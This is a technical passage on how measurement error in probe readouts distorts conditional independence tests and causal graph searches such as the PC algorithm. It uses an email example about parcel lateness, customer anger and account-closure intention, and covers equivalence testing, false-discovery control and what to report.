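Adding noise to a readout shows which way error in that readout pushes the result. Suppose the anger readout has a reliability of 0.75 and the other two are exact, so that the partial correlation is about 0.10 instead of zero. The table shows the effect of adding independent noise with a variance of one third to a single readout.

| Readout with added noise | Partial correlation |
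|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Lateness | 0.08 |
| Intention | 0.08 |
| Anger | 0.15 |

Adding noise to a tested variable moves the result towards zero. Adding noise to the anger readout, which the test conditions on, raises the result. This suggests that the error already in that readout has raised it too. If anger were a collider, adding noise to its readout would shrink the result instead.

An exact readout with the same correlations would respond to the noise in the same way, so the check gives a correction only if the researcher knows the error variance, as in simulation-extrapolation. *BriDGE the gap* applies a similar stress test to causal discovery in behavioural experiments. It perturbs one mediator, a variable that carries part of a treatment's effect, to illustrate how measurement error can make the discovered graph conflict with the researcher's theory.

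### Repeating the test at several sample sizes

On a negative control, a valid test rejects 5% of the time at any sample size. With an anger readout of reliability 0.75, the linked controls give these rates instead:

| Emails | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 400 | 49% |
| 800 | 79% |
| 1,600 | 97% |

The rate rises for the same reason as in Brunner and Austin's regressions. The false partial correlation stays at 0.10, so the test statistic averages about 1 with 100 emails and about 4 with 1,600. Independent error in the tested variables cannot produce this pattern, and errors from poorly trained regressions shrink as the regressions get more data.

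Shared error or a regression with the wrong functional form can also make the rejection rate climb with sample size. If the unlinked controls show no correlation and a more flexible regression gives the same rates, error in Z is the most likely remaining explanation. On the real emails, a climbing rate is not evidence of error, because a real dependence also becomes easier to detect in a larger sample.

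The researcher can draw many random subsets from one large control set. The subsets should be small relative to the set, since otherwise they contain mostly the same emails and the rejection rate is uninformative. With 200 separate samples, the estimate of a true 5% rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### When the test rejects

Suppose the test on the 2,000 real emails gives a partial correlation of 0.10, with p < 0.0001. Each of the following would produce this result.

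*Real dependence.* The shop lets customers close their accounts without a fee after a long delay, so lateness affects their intention directly. Lateness and intention correlate at 0.10 among equally angry customers, and all three probes are accurate.

Lateness and intention are independent given anger, but the anger readout is noisy, with a reliability of 0.75. Conditioning on the readout leaves a quarter of the original covariance, 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.10. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives the same formula for a chain from a genetic variant through one trait to another.

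*Shared error.* The anger readout is exact, but long emails raise both the lateness and the intention readouts. If length adds a variance of 0.077 to each readout, about 7% of the total, the partial correlation is

0.077 / √((0.64 + 0.077)(0.75 + 0.077)) = 0.10,

where 0.64 and 0.75 are the variances of lateness and intention among equally angry customers.

The checks give different results in the three cases. The rejection rates below are for control samples of 2,000 emails.

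| Cause | Partial correlation after correcting the anger readout | Rejections, linked controls | Rejections, unlinked controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dependence | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| Noisy anger readout | 0 | 99% | 5% |
| Shared error | 0.10 | 99% | 89% |

A researcher with a single control sample should look at the estimated correlation as well as the p-value, because failing to reject in one small control sample is weak evidence that the probes are sound. Measurement error can also explain only part of a correlation. If the estimated correlation is 0.06 in the linked controls and 0.10 in the real emails, measurement error probably explains more than half of the result, though this assumes that the probes make the same errors on both sets.

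In some fields a false rejection leads to a missed discovery. Geneticists who suspect that a variant E affects a gene B through a gene A may require E ⊥ B | A before they accept the chain E → A → B. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* suggests that this requirement makes the test miss true regulation when the measurement of A is noisy, because E and B remain correlated after conditioning on that measurement.

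### When the test does not reject

*Confirming the Null* (2024) describes an interpretation of hypothesis tests in which failing to reject the null hypothesis does not constrain what the investigator should believe.

*Equivalence testing* can give positive evidence that a dependence is small. The researcher chooses the smallest partial correlation that would matter, δ, and then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one is that the partial correlation is at least δ, and that of the other is that it is at most −δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

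The interval has to allow for attenuation when the variables are probe readouts. Suppose the anger readout is exact, the lateness and intention readouts have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 among equally angry customers, and δ is 0.10 for the target variables. Both samples below give an estimate of 0.01.

| | 2,000 emails | 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for the readouts | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.13 |
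| Divided by √0.42 ≈ 0.65 | −0.04 to 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| Power to detect a true 0.10 | 83% | 15% |
| Reading | Dependence is below 0.10 | Undecided |

The larger sample supports the claim that any dependence is small. The smaller sample is compatible with no dependence but also with twice the amount that matters, so the test's failure to reject there reflects low power.

The conclusion from the larger sample holds as long as the product of the two reliabilities is at least about 0.22. If they were 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the upper end of the interval would be just over 0.10 and the equivalence test would fail. A researcher who is unsure of the reliabilities should calculate the divisor from their lowest plausible values.

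When Z is noisy, a false dependence can cancel a real one, so dividing by the attenuation factor is not enough. For example, customers still waiting for a parcel may hesitate to close their accounts, which would give lateness a negative direct effect on closure. If the anger readout has a reliability of 0.75 and the true partial correlation is −0.10, the partial correlation computed from the readouts is about 0.01. The researcher should correct for the error in Z before computing the interval. If the researcher knows only an upper limit on that error, the three-answer test of Blom and colleagues can return "unknown".

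### From one test to a causal graph

Researchers who want a whole causal graph run many tests in sequence, and each result influences which tests come next. The *PC algorithm*, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair without conditioning, and delete the connection if the test does not reject independence.
3. Repeat with one conditioning variable, then two, and so on, choosing them only from the pair's current neighbours. Record the set that separated each deleted pair.
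4. Where two unconnected variables have a common neighbour, draw a collider at that neighbour unless it belongs to the recorded set.
5. Direct the remaining connections where the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

In the email example, the same probes can lead PC to delete a real connection or keep a false one. Suppose each probe has a reliability of 0.5, and the lateness and intention readouts correlate at 0.15. With 100 emails, the unconditional test misses this correlation 68% of the time. When that happens, PC deletes the connection between lateness and intention and records an empty separating set. If it keeps the other two connections, it draws lateness → anger ← intention, which wrongly implies that planning to close an account makes customers angry. Dai and colleagues described the same kind of false collider for emissions and lung health.

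With 2,000 emails, PC finds the correlation, but conditioning on the anger readout does not remove it. A false partial correlation of 0.08 remains, and the test detects it about 95% of the time. PC keeps all three connections and cannot direct any of them.

A missed dependence can also leave a false connection in place elsewhere in the graph. *A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (2015) gives an example in which PC wrongly deletes the connection between A and B. Since B is no longer a neighbour of A, PC never tests A against C given B, which might have led it to delete the connection between A and C.

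The damage therefore depends on the order of the tests. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) ran the search on one real data set with 25 random orderings of the variables. Each run returned about 5,000 connections, of which about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs. Their version of the search, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only after it has finished all tests with a given number of conditioning variables. This makes the connections independent of the order, but it requires more tests and does not make each test more accurate.

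An early deletion can cause a later error even with unlimited data. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, describe four variables in which the effects of the first on the third and fourth cancel exactly, so PC deletes the first variable's connections to both. The third and fourth variables are independent only given the first and second together, but PC never runs that test because the first is no longer a neighbour of either. It therefore keeps a false connection between the third and fourth.

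Extra tests can catch some of these mistakes. The conservative version of PC in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) checks every separating set among the neighbours and leaves a direction undecided if the sets conflict. With 100 emails, it would usually find lateness and intention independent both unconditionally and given anger, so it would not draw the collider. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) gives a case where one false dependence between Y and Z suggests the chain X → Y → Z. That chain implies that Y and Z are also dependent given X, so a test that finds them independent given X exposes the error. This doesn't always work, because another graph may fit the faulty results perfectly. Measurement error makes such a fit more likely, since a noisy readout distorts every test that uses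 it, and does so in a consistent way.

Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, objects to PC's rule of deleting a connection whenever a test fails to reject independence. This amounts to repeatedly accepting the null hypothesis in tests that may have little power. He proposes deleting a connection only if an equivalence test shows that the dependence is below a chosen threshold. In his simulations, this kept more of the real connections and gave graphs closer to the true density.

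The proposal is better suited to choosing which variables to adjust for than to searching for new causal links, because a missing connection can bias the estimated effect while an extra one usually does not. With probe readouts, it prevents mistakes caused by low power but not those caused by a noisy Z. In the sample of 100 emails, the 90% interval extends about 0.17 to either side of the estimate, so no connection could pass an equivalence test with a threshold of 0.10. The algorithm would therefore leave all three variables connected, which fairly reflects how little those data show. With 2,000 emails, it would still usually keep the false connection, and the threshold would need to be lowered in line with the reliabilities.

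Zhang and colleagues note that PC can run on the corrected covariance matrix if the researcher knows the error variances. The tests then need wider error bars, as they do for a single corrected correlation.

### Simulated graph searches with noisy variables

Scheines and Ramsey (2017), in *Measurement Error and Causal Discovery*, studied how measurement error affects a search for a whole graph. They generated data from linear models with normal noise, added normal measurement error, and ran FGES, an algorithm that adds and removes connections to improve a score of how well the graph fits the data. According to *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021), even minor error made the learned graphs considerably less accurate in small samples, but with 5,000 observations accuracy stayed relatively high even when error made up 80% of each variable's variance.

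The small-sample result is probably due to lost power. With 100 observations, error that makes up 10% of each variable's variance lowers the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 from 86% to 78%, and a graph contains many connections, each of which could be missed.

The result for 5,000 observations is more surprising, because false dependence should be easier to detect in a large sample. A calculation for a chain of three variables suggests why the false dependence may not have done much harm yet. Suppose neighbours in the chain correlate at 0.5 and every readout has a reliability of 0.2. Readouts of neighbours then correlate at 0.10, while the false partial correlation between the ends is 0.04. A search that uses BIC, a common score, adds a connection if its test statistic exceeds about √(ln n), which is 2.9 for 5,000 observations. The real connections have statistics near 7 and the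 false one has a statistic near 2.9, so the search adds the false one about half the time. With 50,000 observations, the false connection's statistic is about 9 and the threshold is 3.3. The search would then almost always add it, so good accuracy at 5,000 observations doesn't guarantee good accuracy in a larger study.

A researcher can run a similar simulation for their own data. *A new method for estimating causal model learning accuracy* (2022) learns a graph, fits its parameters, simulates new data from the fitted model and runs the search again on the new data. Because the graph that generated the simulated data is known, the researcher can count how many of its connections the second search finds and how many of the connections it finds are in that graph. For probe readouts, they should also add measurement error to the simulated data, matching the estimated reliabilities. Otherwise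 the simulation assumes exact readouts and will make the search look too accurate.

### Correcting for many tests

A graph search runs so many tests that chance mistakes are likely. With ten variables, testing each of the 45 pairs alone and then given each of the other eight variables takes up to 405 tests. *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* shows that for p variables and conditioning sets of up to m variables, the number of possible tests grows as p^(m+2). The paper bounds the probability of at least one mistake by this number times the largest error probability of a single test.

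The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00012 for 405. This limits the probability of even one false positive, but it also causes many missed dependences, and in a graph search those delete real connections. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported dependences that are false, is less strict. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

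p_(k) ≤ kα / (M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)).

It then rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the tests, which matters here because the tests reuse the same columns.

Controlling the error rate across a list of tests does not automatically control it across the connections in a graph. PC keeps a connection only if every test of that pair rejects independence, so the connection's p-value is the largest from those tests. If an earlier missed dependence made PC skip the test with the largest p-value, the connection will look better supported than it is. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) warns that missed dependences can make its error bounds too small in this way.

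Jahn and colleagues prove a bound for the graph itself. Their version of PC chooses conditioning sets from a wider neighbourhood, applies a modified Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure and returns a set of possible graphs. For the most accurate graph in that set, the expected share of false connections is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has and p is the probability that a preliminary search for neighbours misses something. With Δ = 4 and both α and p at 0.01, the bound is 6%. Their definition also counts a connection as false if its direction implies a dependence that does not exist. The proof assumes linear relationships, normal variables, no unmeasured common causes and a weak form of faithfulness.

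Corrections for multiple testing assume valid p-values, so they can't help when a noisy Z makes the p-values invalid for the target variables. In the example with 2,000 emails and an anger readout of reliability 0.75, the false dependence passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 405 tests about 70% of the time.

### What to report

A reader can judge a conditional independence result on probe readouts if the report states:

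- **Target variables:** what each readout stands for, such as the customer's own rating of their anger.
- **Reliabilities:** one for each readout, with an interval, the method of estimation and the texts it applies to.
- **Assumed error structure:** whether the errors are independent, shared or related to other targets, and what evidence supports this.
- **Test and kernel:** the kernel widths, the regressions, the sample sizes for training and testing, and any correction for many tests.
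- **Controls:** the results for negative controls and planted dependences, including those that failed.
- **Range of error:** the reliabilities for which the conclusion holds, such as "the partial correlation is positive if the anger readout's reliability is above 0.75".
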